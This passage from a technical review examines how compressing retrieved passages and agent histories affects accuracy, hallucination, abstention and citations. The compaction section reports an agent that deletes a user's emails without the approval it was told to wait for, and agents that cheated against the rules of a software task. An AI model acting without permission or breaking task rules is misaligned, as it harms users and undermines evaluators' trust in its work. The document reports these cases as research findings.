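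The formula also gives a rough break-even point. If the rescue share stays at 19.1% and the damage rate at 35.7%, the net change is zero when raw accuracy is 19.1/0.357, or about 53%. A reader with higher raw accuracy would lose more correct answers than it gained. This is only an illustration, because it treats averages over 20 readers as the rates of a single reader.

It also overstates the benefit of compression. A better reader makes fewer mistakes, so the share of answers that compression corrects should fall as raw accuracy rises. RECOMP corrected 19.1% of all answers, which is 28.5% of the 67.0% that were wrong. If compression instead corrects a fixed 28.5% of wrong answers and still turns 35.7% of right answers wrong, it breaks even where 0.285 × (1 − a) = 0.357 × a, which gives a raw accuracy a of about 44%. At these rates, a reader with 20% raw accuracy would gain about 16 points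 and one with 60% would lose about 10.

The rates also depend on the compressor and the questions, so neither 44% nor 53% is a threshold to apply elsewhere. A developer can measure the rates for another system the same way, by running a few hundred questions with and without compression, counting rescues and damage separately, and reading the damaged answers to see what the compressor dropped. Some of those answers will still be correct, because exact match can count a change of wording as damage.

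### Comparisons inside one pipeline

Li, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *S2G-RAG*, isolated the compressor another way, by swapping it and keeping the rest of the pipeline the same. Their system searches up to four times per question. After each search, a model lists the numbers of the useful sentences, and a program copies those sentences into the evidence. A second model then judges whether the evidence is sufficient and, if not, decides what to search for next.

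These are the results on HotpotQA with Llama 3 8B as the reader:

| Evidence kept after each search | Exact match | Share of text kept |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences selected by number | 43.3% | 35% |
| RECOMP, extractive | 41.4% | 49% |
| Raw text | 39.5% | 100% |
| Written summary | 36.9% | 38% |
| RECOMP, abstractive | 34.9% | 19% |

Both methods that copy sentences were more accurate than the raw text, while both that write new text were less accurate. The selected sentences and the written summary are about equally long, so length cannot explain the difference between them. In a system that searches repeatedly, a mistake in an early summary can misdirect the next search, which may be why summaries did badly here but well in the HotpotQA tests with a fixed set of paragraphs.

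The comparison favours the system's own method because Li, Zou and colleagues trained the judging model on evidence that the pipeline had collected. The model had therefore learned to work with selected sentences rather than with raw text or summaries.

#### How much text to keep

In *PoC*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the compression ratio instead of the compressor. They pruned tokens with LLMLingua-2 and used Llama 3.1 8B as the reader. On four of the five question sets, average accuracy rose steadily as they kept more of the text. The case for summarising predicts the opposite, but this is a weak test of it because LLMLingua-2 ignores the question when it prunes.

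TriviaQA was the exception. Accuracy peaked at a ratio of about 0.435, so the reader did better with less than half of the text than with all of it. Zhao and colleagues think the TriviaQA documents contain a lot of noise, which moderate pruning removes. The larger study found no such gain on TriviaQA, where summaries lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, but the two studies used different documents, compressors and readers.

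For a single question, the score often stays perfect as the text shrinks, then drops to zero when the compressor deletes one critical piece. The average score can therefore decline gradually even though many questions are unaffected and some fail completely. No single compression ratio suits every question. The compressor can safely delete the words about construction from Passage A, for example, but not "March 2001".

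Zhao and colleagues responded by training a small model to predict how far each text can shrink before the score falls below a chosen level. Averaged over all compression ratios, this raised F1 from 49.2 to 67.5 on TriviaQA and by 0.2 to 2.4 points on the other four question sets. The prediction target caps every score at its level without compression, so the model learns to avoid compression that lowers the score but not to look for compression that raises it.

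#### Evidence cards at TREC

TREC is a long-running series of evaluations in which research teams run their systems on shared tasks. In its 2025 RAG task, every team could start from the same 100 retrieved segments per topic and had to write a short answer with citations. Li and Yu, in *Submodular Evidence Selection for Grounded Answer Generation in TREC RAG 2025*, describe an entry that works in three steps:

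1. A program picks 24 segments that are relevant, add new information and come from varied websites.
2. A small GPT-5 model shortens each segment to an "evidence card" of at most 55 words.
3. A larger model writes six to ten sentences, each citing one or more cards.

The comparison run used the same 24 segments but no language model. One rule kept up to two sentences from each segment, choosing those that shared the most words with the topic, and another rule assembled the answer from them. For 20 topics, the scorers counted how many essential facts each answer fully covered. The version with written cards scored 0.35 and the rule-based version scored 0.18.

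This is weak evidence for the cards, because the two runs differ in how they write the answer as well as in how they shorten the evidence. A model that writes fluent sentences from several sources would probably cover more facts with either kind of card. Li and Yu did not submit a run in which the larger model read the 24 segments directly, which would have separated the two effects.

### Cost and delay

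Shortening the text reduces the time and compute the reader needs, but the compressor adds some of its own. Zhao and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B took 5.3 seconds to process 32,768 tokens and 0.37 seconds after pruning to a fifth of that length, which is 14.5 times as fast. Prediction and pruning take about 29 milliseconds for every 512 tokens. Processing the full text's 64 pieces one after another would therefore add about 1.9 seconds, bringing the total to about 2.2 seconds, still less than half the original time. Processing the pieces in parallel would reduce the delay.

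In S2G-RAG, sentence selection cut the time per question from 1.96 to 1.61 seconds because later steps had less text to process. Summaries that target a question reduce cost only if the model that writes them is cheaper than the reader model, or if the reader model uses the same summary several times.

### Counting invented answers

These results all measure right answers or covered facts, and hallucination can rise even as accuracy improves. Suppose a reader model is given 100 questions with raw passages and produces 33 right answers, 40 abstentions and 27 invented answers. With summaries, it produces 40 right answers, 20 abstentions and 40 invented answers, so accuracy rises by 7 percentage points while the rate of invented answers rises by 13.

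Accuracy can serve as a proxy for hallucination only when the passages contain the answer and the reader almost never abstains, because wrong answers then fall by as much as right ones rise. Even then, a right answer may come from the reader's memory rather than the passages. Accuracy does not measure hallucination on unanswerable questions. LongMemEval includes some of these, but Panthi and Abdelfattah report results on them only as part of the overall average.

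Few studies count how often a model invents facts or abstains with and without compression of the retrieved text. Those that do mostly test pruning or filtering, and none of those below compares raw passages with a question-focused summary on unanswerable questions.

#### Hand-labelled answers

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*, labelled hallucinations by hand in answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. They compared six compressors, most of them set to remove half the text, and a baseline that kept random words. The table shows their results for questions about long documents, with 120 answers per row:

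| Text given to the reader | Answers with any hallucination | Average share of statements hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% | 8% |
| LongLLMLingua | 24% | 12% |
| LLMLingua-2 | 27% | 14% |
| LLMLingua | 31% | 15% |
| Selective Context | 34% | 17% |
| SCRL | 39% | 18% |
| KiS | 41% | 21% |
| Random words | 65% | 48% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that every method increases hallucination. The share of hallucinated statements did rise with every method, but the share of answers containing a hallucination fell with three of the six. With LongLLMLingua, it fell from 33% to 24%, a difference of only about 11 answers out of 120, which could be chance. In the answers that did contain a hallucination, half of the statements were wrong (12% ÷ 24%), compared with about a quarter with the original text (8% ÷ 33%).

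KiS, the only one of the six methods that rewrites the text instead of deleting words, did worst on both measures. It dates from 2021 and does not take the question into account, so this result does not show how well modern summaries would do.

The same study shows that accuracy can improve while hallucination gets worse. On questions that draw on several long documents, LongLLMLingua raised F1 from 9.5 to 33.4, but the share of hallucinated statements in the long-document sample rose from 8% to 12%. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the hallucinations to lost information, which the reader models replaced with guesses.

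*EffComp* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 25% to 53% for three compressors, but these rates describe the compressed texts, not the answers that readers gave from them. *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs* (2025) compares answers with and without compression. Compared with answers from the uncompressed text, answers were less faithful to the source when a method had turned the text into a few numerical vectors, but less prone to hallucination when LLMLingua had pruned the text and left the remaining words readable.

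#### When compression removes the answer

When a passage loses the words that carry the answer, a model may abstain or make up an answer, and the difference matters to a user. In *Compression-Aware Abstention*, Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari (2026) deleted tokens from passages and recorded whether those words survived. They did not survive in 366 cases, and Qwen2.5 7B gave a confident wrong answer in 232 of these (63%). In one case, the pruning deleted the name of a film distributor's founder, Mike Medavoy, and the model answered "Kevin Smith". The rest of the passage still read as relevant, which makes this kind of loss hard for a reader to notice.

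With 80% of the tokens kept, a model instructed to abstain when evidence was missing refused about half of the questions it still had the evidence to answer. Training worked better. It reduced the wrong answers from 232 to 7, and the trained model refused only 3% of the answerable questions.

Compression can also make a model less likely to abstain when the document is irrelevant to the question. *Cartridges++* (2026) studies a method that trains a compact memory of a document, stored as numbers inside the model instead of as text. On questions about a different document, models with the trained memory abstained at most 10% of the time, compared with 36% to 98% for models with the full text, no text or a pruned memory. This result may not apply to written summaries, which work differently.

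#### A filter that can report nothing found

The most direct test on unanswerable questions examines filtering. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) gave models a tool that searches Wikipedia, and made 557 questions unanswerable by hiding the articles with the answers. They compared an ordinary search tool, which still returns its top five passages, with tools that could instead return a message saying no reliable results were found.

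The table shows how often Qwen3 8B abstained on the unanswerable questions. The last two columns give its accuracy on the same questions with the articles restored.

| What the tool does | Abstained, Natural Questions | Abstained, HotpotQA | Accuracy, Natural Questions | Accuracy, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns five passages | 15.2% | 12.3% | 31.5% | 28.0% |
| Reranker returns all five or reports nothing found | 29.2% | 32.0% | 31.5% | 30.0% |
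| Reranker drops weak passages and reports if none are left | 31.5% | 35.7% | 33.5% | 28.7% |
| Language model drops weak passages and reports if none are left | 53.7% | 57.0% | 30.4% | 27.0% |
| Reports nothing found exactly when it should | 90.7% | 97.3% | 31.5% | 28.0% |

A strict filter more than tripled abstention, so an intermediate step can reduce fabrication. But the second and third rows suggest that the benefit comes mainly from the message rather than the cleaner text, since dropping weak passages raised abstention by only 2 to 4 points beyond what the message achieved.

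The strict filter also wrongly reported a failed search at least once for 28% of the answerable questions from Natural Questions and 34% of those from HotpotQA. Qwen3 8B lost only about a point of accuracy, probably because it would have got many of those questions wrong anyway. The loss was larger for Claude Haiku 4.5, a better reader, whose accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 54.0% to 45.3%.

The wording of the message mattered less than whether the passages were still there. Across three models that mostly followed the message, an explanation without the passages led to abstention on 83.7% of the unanswerable questions, and an empty list of results led to abstention on 79.4%. An empty result may therefore be safer than it appeared from the Minecraft figures without retrieval, at least when the prompt shows that a search took place. A warning that the passages might be irrelevant, followed by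 the passages, led to abstention on only 29.2%, compared with 24.4% for the ordinary tool. This suggests that flagging weak evidence may help little if the evidence stays in the prompt.

The message had little effect on the strongest models in the test. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 abstained on 1.4% of the unanswerable questions with the ordinary tool and on 3.2% when the tool correctly reported that it had found nothing. They answered from memory instead and were right on 39% of the questions. Those right answers are correct hallucinations because the sources did not support them. A system prompt instruction to answer "unknown" when there was no supporting evidence raised abstention to 17.3%, but the models still answered most questions that their sources could not settle.

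## What summaries leave out or change

On HotpotQA, the compressor RECOMP turned more than a third of the readers' right answers into wrong ones. That rate shows how often compression did damage, but not what went wrong in the text. There are at least five kinds of error, shown here with invented sentences about the Harwick trams:

| Error | Source | Compressed text |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted fact | Construction of the Harwick line ended in 1998, and the line carried passengers from March 2001. | Harwick tram line: completed in 1998. |
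| Lost qualifier | The line will reach the airport if the council finds the money. | The line will reach the airport. |
| Broken reference | The Harwick line replaced the harbour railway. The railway closed in 1962. | The Harwick line replaced the harbour railway. It closed in 1962. |
| Swapped relation | The city sued the builder over the delay. | The builder sued the city over the delay. |
| Prior belief in place of a source fact | The trams run on batteries. | The trams run on overhead power lines. |

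A compressor can omit facts, drop qualifiers and break references even when it only copies sentences. Swapped relations and claims from the model's memory usually appear when it rewrites the text. Reader models also face conflicts between memory and text, but a compressor resolves them before the reader model receives the summary.

The omitted opening date shows how a true summary can lead to a false answer. Suppose a reader is asked when the line opened to passengers and sees only "Harwick tram line: completed in 1998". The reader can easily take "completed" to mean "ready for passengers" and confidently answer "1998". A careful reader of Passage A could avoid this mistake, because the passage gives both the completion date and the opening date. Checking the summary against Passage A does not reveal the problem, because construction did end in 1998.

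### Facts that go missing

How many facts survive summarising depends on how much the text shrinks and how much of it is repetition. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, tested an extreme case by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 a list of 2,000 invented facts about drug compounds, such as how strongly compound DRG-0042 binds to a particular target. The model shortened the list from 111,000 characters to about 3,000 (36.7×) without being told which facts it would need later. Asked about 20 randomly chosen facts, it answered 40% correctly from the summary, said it lacked the information for the other 60%, and gave no wrong answers.

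The absence of wrong answers is encouraging, but 20 questions from a single run can't rule out a true error rate of up to about 14%. The 40% is also hard to believe. The original facts average about 55 characters each, so 3,000 characters have room for about 54 of them, or less than 3% of the list. Abbreviation could fit in more, but hardly 800. A second test in the same paper found much heavier losses with the same model, even at milder compression:

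| Compression | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| 2× | 25% | 10% | 80% | 0% |
| 5× | 0% | 20% | 45% | 20% |
| 10× | 0% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| 20× | 0% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Every score is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about 20 questions per cell, so the differences between models are imprecise, but the overall decline is clear. The test is close to a worst case for summarising, because no fact on the list repeats another and the model did not see the question before summarising. A summary of ten passages written to answer one question needs to preserve much less.

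Zahn and Chana propose storing each fact as a separate record (a "knowledge object") containing its subject, relation, value and source. A model turns the user's question into a key, and a program looks up the matching record. This method scored 100% in the same tests, as expected when nothing shortens the records. It failed on 20% of questions with unusual wording, because the key didn't match the record.

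Reader models don't always report that a fact is missing, and in the pruning test by Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari, the reader usually guessed instead. The type of fact may explain part of the contrast. A model has no obvious guess for the binding strength of an invented compound, but it can easily produce a name for the founder of a film distributor.

*SARA* (Jin, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes both reactions. It found that readers of over-compressed text often become too cautious and conclude that the answer is not there. The paper gives ICAE as an example, which turns text into vectors (lists of numbers that the reader processes in place of words), but does not report how often this happened. With xRAG, which compresses all the evidence into a single vector, the reader instead named tasks, such as machine translation, that the documents did not support.

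Their own system keeps the best passages as ordinary text and turns only the rest into vectors. To check what information the vectors kept, they used a model to convert some of them back into text. One original sentence described a labelling scheme that could extend to "non-collaborative dialog tasks". In the recovered version, this became "different tasks", which is much broader. In a test with ten passages, F1 rose from 38.5 with one passage kept as text to 41.6 with eight.

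### Qualifiers in financial filings

A summary can keep all the main figures and still mislead if it drops the information needed to interpret them. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 300 management discussions from quarterly filings and 297 earnings call transcripts, all from large US companies. GPT-5.4-mini reduced each document to 20 bullet points, about 4% of its original length.

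Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then read either the original or the summary and judged whether it pointed to a loss of more than 5% on the company's shares over the next quarter, a gain of more than 5%, or neither. Reading the summary instead of the original changed the verdict for 31.5% of the filings and 24.9% of the calls. Some of these changes are due to chance, since the verdict also changed for 7.0% of the filings and 5.7% of the calls when the models reread the originals.

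To find what the summaries had lost, the researchers had a model split each filing into individual facts and label each one. A headline fact carries the main signal, such as a rise in sales. A context fact affects how to interpret a headline fact, for example by showing that the rise had a one-off cause. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries.

Lee and colleagues then added the missing context facts to the summaries that had changed a verdict. This restored the original verdict for 37% of the filings, compared with 16–19% when they added the same number of boilerplate or random facts. Almost half of the recoveries might therefore have happened with any extra text. Lost context explains some of the changed verdicts, but probably a minority. For the earnings calls, the gap was narrower, at 33% compared with 19–27%.

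One call shows how losing a qualifier can change a verdict. Lockheed Martin's management said the opportunity from Golden Dome, a US missile defence project, was fluid and could not yet be quantified. It also warned that it could not rule out further problems with older programmes. GPT-5.4-mini's summary listed munitions and Golden Dome as "the main new upside" and left out the warning. Gemini gave a neutral verdict from the full transcript but a positive one from the summary.

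Prompting the summarising model to keep comparisons, caveats and offsetting evidence, still within 20 bullet points, reduced the share of filings with a changed verdict from 31.5% to 21.2%. For the calls, the share fell only from 24.9% to 22.1%, which could be chance. The new prompt also included the information that another model would judge the shares from the summary, and an instruction that the summary should lead to the same judgement as the source, so some of the gain may come from these additions. Allowing up to 40 bullet points was not enough by itself. In a smaller test with that limit, verdicts still changed much more often than on a second reading of the original.

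The verdict also depends on which model writes the summary. When two different models summarised the same document, the verdicts based on their summaries agreed only about 75% of the time. Lee and colleagues built an agent that takes two summaries by different models, checks where they disagree against the source and picks the better-supported summary. This reduced changed verdicts to 19.5% for filings and 19.9% for calls, but the improvement over the context prompt alone was not statistically significant.

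The verdict on the full document may be wrong, so a summary that changes the verdict does not necessarily make it worse. The researchers therefore also used a commercial forecasting product to compare predictions with actual share returns. Ordinary summaries reduced the correlation between predicted and actual rankings by about an eighth compared with the full documents, while the agent's summaries increased it by 8.3%. The paper reports only these relative changes, so it is unclear how good any of the forecasts were.

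### Whether larger compressors are more faithful

*When Less is More* (2026) found that, beyond a certain size, larger models keep facts less reliably when they compress text into vectors. The finding does not apply to written summaries. In the experiments, one model turns a text into a short series of vectors, and a second model, usually Llama 8B, tries to reconstruct the text from them. The researchers tested nine compressors with 0.6 to 90 billion parameters, each at three compression rates.

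They asked questions about the reconstructed texts to test for two kinds of error. For prior beliefs, they used texts that contradict common knowledge, such as one that gives Einstein's birthplace as France, and checked whether the altered fact survived. For changed relations, they asked about details such as who did what to whom. These are the results at 16× compression, with word overlap measured by BLEU, where 1 is a perfect match:

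| Compressor | Word overlap with the original | Right on altered facts | Right on relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.86 | 83% | 83% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.85 | 67% | 66% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.81 | 82% | 83% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.86 | 65% | 60% |

The 90B compressor reproduced more of the wording than the 3B one but got many more of the details wrong. In one reconstruction, a "blue-banded bee" became a "honey bee", and the flower shook pollen onto the bee, whereas in the original the bee shook pollen loose from the flower. Ordinary question answering also got worse with a larger compressor. On MuSiQue, F1 was 33.3 with the original text, 24.1 with the 0.6B compressor and 14.6 with the 32B one.

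The researchers found that vectors from larger compressors made the reconstructing model's next-word predictions less certain. This uncertainty could let a more familiar word replace the right one, although the evidence for that link is a correlation. The task also differs from summarising because the model is meant to reproduce the source word for word, while a summary is supposed to change the wording.

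The available evidence on written summaries suggests the opposite. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) had models of different sizes summarise scientific papers from the QASPER question set. In all three model families, larger models wrote shorter summaries that preserved more information about the source and led to more accurate answers. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because the summary test did not focus on facts that contradict what a model has learned. A large model might write better summaries overall and still change an unusual fact to match what it has learned.

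Summaries of several documents can also contain a lot of invented material. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) had five models summarise the information on a given topic in sets of news articles or conversations, much as a compressor does with retrieved passages. On average, up to 75% of the content was hallucinated, and hallucinations were more common towards the end of the summaries. Current models may do much better. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) examined hallucinations towards the end of long summaries of single documents, using four small models and texts that included medical papers and government reports. If errors still cluster at the end, a compressor should stop writing once it has covered the question.

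### Repeated summaries in AI agents

An AI agent that searches or writes code for hours can fill its context window. Most agent software then has a model summarise the work so far, discards the history and continues from the summary. This is called compaction, and it may happen many times in one task. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a detail left out of one summary will be missing from later ones unless the agent finds it again.

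Zahn and Chana measured how much survives repeated summarising, using a simulated 88-turn conversation about a software project. It contained 20 decisions that departed from common practice, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three. The share of decisions that survived intact was 91% after one summary, 62% after two and 46% after three. The loss may not be due to repetition alone, because total compression also rose from 9× to 31×. When a decision was missing, the model confidently used the usual default instead.

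Instructions about what not to do are especially easy to lose in a summary. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asks an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told to. The agent complies at first, but the compaction summary leaves out this condition and describes the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. The agent then deletes messages without approval. In SWE-Natural, one of the study's test sets, at most 28.6% of such side conditions remained after compaction.

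Ordinary test scores may not reveal these losses. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran agents on long tasks such as reproducing research papers and rebuilding software, and triggered compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted its history about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and about twice at the highest, yet its scores barely changed. Claude Opus 4.6's scores also barely changed. Both models have context windows of about a million tokens. But GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on the paper-reproduction task at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards.

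The software task came with three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the reference program, must not use the internet and must write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, even though the summarising prompt asked for constraints that should persist. The tenth left out 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Some of this rise may come from the mix of models, because the one that kept the most rules also compacted less often than the other two:

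| Model | Rules missing from a summary, on average | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |

A language model judged which rules were present in each summary. One of the researchers labelled 110 summaries without seeing the model's verdicts and largely agreed with them. In most of the disagreements, the model had counted a rule as present when the researcher had not, so the true losses may be slightly higher. The missing rules do not explain why some agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

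Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users gave 269 instructions in total before a compaction. The next summary dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. They suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on the information needed to continue the task, which doesn't include the restrictions.

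The choice of summarising model also affected scores. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as before on the paper-reproduction task, but GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43.

### What an agent can look up again

An agent's code, notes and results usually stay on disk. If a summary omits the name of a function, the agent can find it by opening the file, which takes a little time but need not cause an error. But a rule from the user's first message may exist only in the discarded history. Salle and colleagues argue that this is why scores can hold steady while rules disappear. The tests measure finished work, and the agent can recover most of what it needs to finish.

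Saving a copy of the full history does not automatically solve the problem. When Salle and colleagues saved one and put the file's location in the summary, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same on the paper-reproduction task as without the file, and GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The researchers did not report whether agents recovered more of the rules. An agent has no reason to search the file unless it detects that the summary may be missing something.

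Looking things up again also has a cost, which Shuyu Liu (2026), in *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?*, measured in a simulated planning exercise. The agent had 24 turns to complete ten tasks with hidden rules, and it could query the simulation about tasks and resources. The study compared two ways of cutting the history to a fifth of its length. One kept only the latest turns, while the other also kept a digest of facts from earlier turns, which a program extracted without rewriting. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, the results were:

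| History supplied | Tasks completed | Queries per run |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 80% | 19.0 |
| Latest turns only | 72% | 55.1 |
| Fact digest and latest turns | 83% | 19.5 |

The two shortened histories had the same length limit, so the difference in queries comes from what they kept. The differences in completed tasks are less certain, because each figure comes from only ten runs and the scores varied between batches. With only the latest turns, GPT-5.5 completed about as many tasks (85%) as with the full history (80%), but it made about three times as many queries (63.9 compared with 21.0). Counting only completed tasks would not have shown this increase.

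Liu then varied the contents of the digest. A digest of randomly chosen facts reduced queries by about 22% compared with no digest, as much as one made up of the facts the agent had needed most often in an earlier run. But when made-up facts about non-existent tasks and resources replaced some of the real ones, queries rose by 57% compared with the real digest. Here, the facts had to be real and relevant, but it didn't matter which ones the digest included. That may be because the agent could recover any omitted fact with a single query. The choice would matter more when summarising a document in which only one sentence gives the correct date.

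Liu also restored two kinds of missing information to the history that kept only the latest turns. Adding back facts that the agent could query again cut its total actions from 72.9 to 35.8. Adding back facts that existed only in the history, such as why an earlier attempt had failed, barely reduced its actions but raised completion from 66% to 78%. In a second environment, a simulated household where the agent could look around again, shortening the history did not increase queries. This is weak evidence because the agent completed only about 10% of the household tasks even with its full history.

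In a RAG system, the original passages play the role of files on disk. If the reader can reopen Passage A, it can recover the date March 2001 when the summary omits it, but it has no reason to check if the summary gives 1998 instead. User instructions need different treatment because searching the documents won't recover them. Software that keeps the original task prompt outside the summary can't lose the prompt's rules through compaction, but it would also have to preserve instructions the user adds later.

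## Tracing and checking answers built on summaries

A checker given only the summary will pass an answer that repeats the summary's mistakes, such as the wrong opening date of 1998 for the Harwick line.

Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, uses the term "attribution laundering" for treating agreement with a compressor's text as support from the original sources. In one example, the reader is asked how many state parks Virginia has. It answers 34 and cites a document that gives the same number. The number may well be right, but the document is the compressor's own summary, with no link to a source that a user could check.

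### Citation precision and recall

Two scores for citations come from Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. Both rely on an entailment model:

- Citation recall is 1 for a sentence if the passages it cites, taken together, support it, and 0 otherwise. An answer's recall is the average over its sentences.
- Citation precision is 1 for a citation if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if its passage does not support the sentence alone and the other cited passages still support the sentence without it. An answer's precision is the average over its citations.

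Suppose an answer has two sentences. The first, "The Harwick line carried passengers from March 2001", cites Passages A and B. The second, "It cost £40 million to build", cites Passage B. Passage A is enough to support the first sentence, so that sentence has a recall of 1 and its citation of Passage B is irrelevant. Nothing supports the second sentence, so its recall is 0. The answer's citation recall is the average of the two, 1/2, and its precision is 1/3 because only one of the three citations counts.

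An answer can score highly without being useful. When Gao, Yen and colleagues used the top retrieved passage as the answer and had it cite itself, it scored 99.4% on both recall and precision but contained fewer of the right facts than a model's answers did. The automatic verdicts also contain errors, partly because the entailment model cannot detect partial support. They matched human labels 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision.

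### An early test with summaries

In 2023, GPT-3.5 could fit only about five 100-word passages in its prompt. Gao, Yen and colleagues tried replacing them with ten summaries or ten snippets copied from the passages. Each summary covered one passage, so a citation still led to a source. They used ambiguous questions with several short answers (ASQA), questions that ask for a list (QAMPARI) and "how" or "why" questions from Reddit (ELI5). Correctness is the share of expected facts or answers that the response contained, and the scoring differs between the sets.

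| Questions | Text given to the reader | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 5 passages | 40.4% | 73.6% | 72.5% |
| ASQA | 10 summaries | 43.3% | 68.9% | 61.8% |
| ASQA | 10 snippets | 41.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
| QAMPARI | 5 passages | 20.8% | 20.5% | 20.9% |
| QAMPARI | 10 summaries | 23.6% | 23.6% | 25.7% |
| QAMPARI | 10 snippets | 24.5% | 22.9% | 24.9% |
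| ELI5 | 5 passages | 12.0% | 51.1% | 50.0% |
| ELI5 | 10 summaries | 12.5% | 51.5% | 48.2% |
| ELI5 | 10 snippets | 14.3% | 50.4% | 45.0% |

Summaries made answers more correct on both ASQA and QAMPARI, but they made citations less reliable on ASQA and more reliable on QAMPARI. Rewriting is probably not the main cause of the decline in citations on ASQA, because copied snippets led to even worse ones. Having ten sources does not explain much of the decline either, since a version of GPT-3.5 with a larger context window lost only 1.5 points of citation precision on ASQA when it went from five full passages to ten.

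Letting the model open the full passages while it wrote from summaries brought citation recall on ASQA back to 73.4%, but correctness fell to 39.1%.

### Checking the same citations against summaries and sources

Other compressors merge several passages into one text without recording where each part came from. Mody tested how much this matters by giving one reader model, Qwen2.5 7B, six versions of the same evidence. The test used 944 ASQA questions, each with five passages, and 976 QASPER questions about research papers, each with the full paper, which averaged about 4,700 tokens.

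The six versions were:

- the full text
- the top passages or sentences chosen by a reranker
- sentences chosen by an extractive compressor
- a variant of extraction that merges near-duplicate sentences and cites all of them
- RECOMP's written summaries
- text pruned by LLMLingua-2

RECOMP does not record its sources, and Mody's set-up did not record them for LLMLingua-2, so a program had to look for them afterwards:

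1. It ranks the source sentences by how similar their wording is to a piece of the compressed text.
2. An entailment model reads the top ten one at a time and keeps each sentence that supports the whole piece by itself.
3. The program scores the reader's citations against the sentences it kept. If it kept none, the citation scores zero.

The table shows results for summaries with a target length of a quarter of the original, though RECOMP's came out much shorter. A claim is one sentence of the answer, and it counts as unsupported if the evidence it cites does not support it.

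| Questions | Text given to the reader | Share kept | Citation precision, against text seen | Citation precision, against sources | Unsupported claims, against text seen | Unsupported claims, against sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Full text | 100% | 0.51 | 0.51 | 44% | 44% |
| ASQA | Reranked | 20% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 37% | 36% |
| ASQA | Extracted sentences | 26% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 46% | 46% |
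| ASQA | Extracted and merged | 26% | 0.49 | 0.48 | 45% | 46% |
| ASQA | RECOMP summary | 8% | 0.86 | 0.12 | 17% | 88% |
| ASQA | LLMLingua-2 | 26% | 0.53 | 0.10 | 51% | 90% |
| QASPER | Full text | 100% | 0.48 | 0.48 | 53% | 53% |
| QASPER | Reranked | 25% | 0.39 | 0.39 | 60% | 59% |
| QASPER | Extracted sentences | 25% | 0.43 | 0.43 | 48% | 48% |
| QASPER | Extracted and merged | 25% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 45% | 45% |
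| QASPER | RECOMP summary | 2% | 0.55 | 0.06 | 50% | 95% |
| QASPER | LLMLingua-2 | 25% | 0.42 | 0.11 | 65% | 91% |

RECOMP has the best citations on ASQA by a wide margin when judged against its own summaries, but nearly the worst when judged against the sources. A developer who checked only against the summaries would conclude that summarising had cut unsupported claims from 44% to 17%.

### Why the real gap may be smaller

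The 88% is probably too high, because the search for sources can miss support. Ranking by wording can overlook a paraphrase. Requiring one sentence to support the whole piece misses support spread across several sentences, and summaries are largely meant to combine facts. If the passage names the Harwick line in one sentence and gives its opening date in the next, neither sentence alone supports "The Harwick line carried passengers from March 2001". The program found a supporting sentence for only 41% of RECOMP's summary text on ASQA.

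An earlier check of RECOMP also suggests a smaller gap. Xu and colleagues, who developed it, found that the passages fully supported 67–83% of the summaries they examined. If at most a third of the summaries contain an error and 83% of the reader's claims follow from the summaries, then about half of the claims or more should follow from the sources, but Mody measured 12%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions.

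The same entailment model picked the source sentences and scored the citations, so a mistake in the first step could repeat in the second. Mody therefore rescored 100 questions from each set with a different model. On ASQA, RECOMP's precision was 0.78 against the summaries and 0.13 against the sources, or 0.14 when the second model also picked the source sentences. The gap does not depend on one model, but both models worked from the same lists of ten candidates and under the same one-sentence rule. For LLMLingua-2 on QASPER, the two models gave the same verdict on only 50.3% of the candidate sentences.

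No human checked a sample of the verdicts, and Mody treats the overall direction of the bias as unknown. The bias doesn't affect the finding that RECOMP's output has no recorded sources. A checker that accepts only recorded links would therefore reject every claim based on that output, including the true ones.

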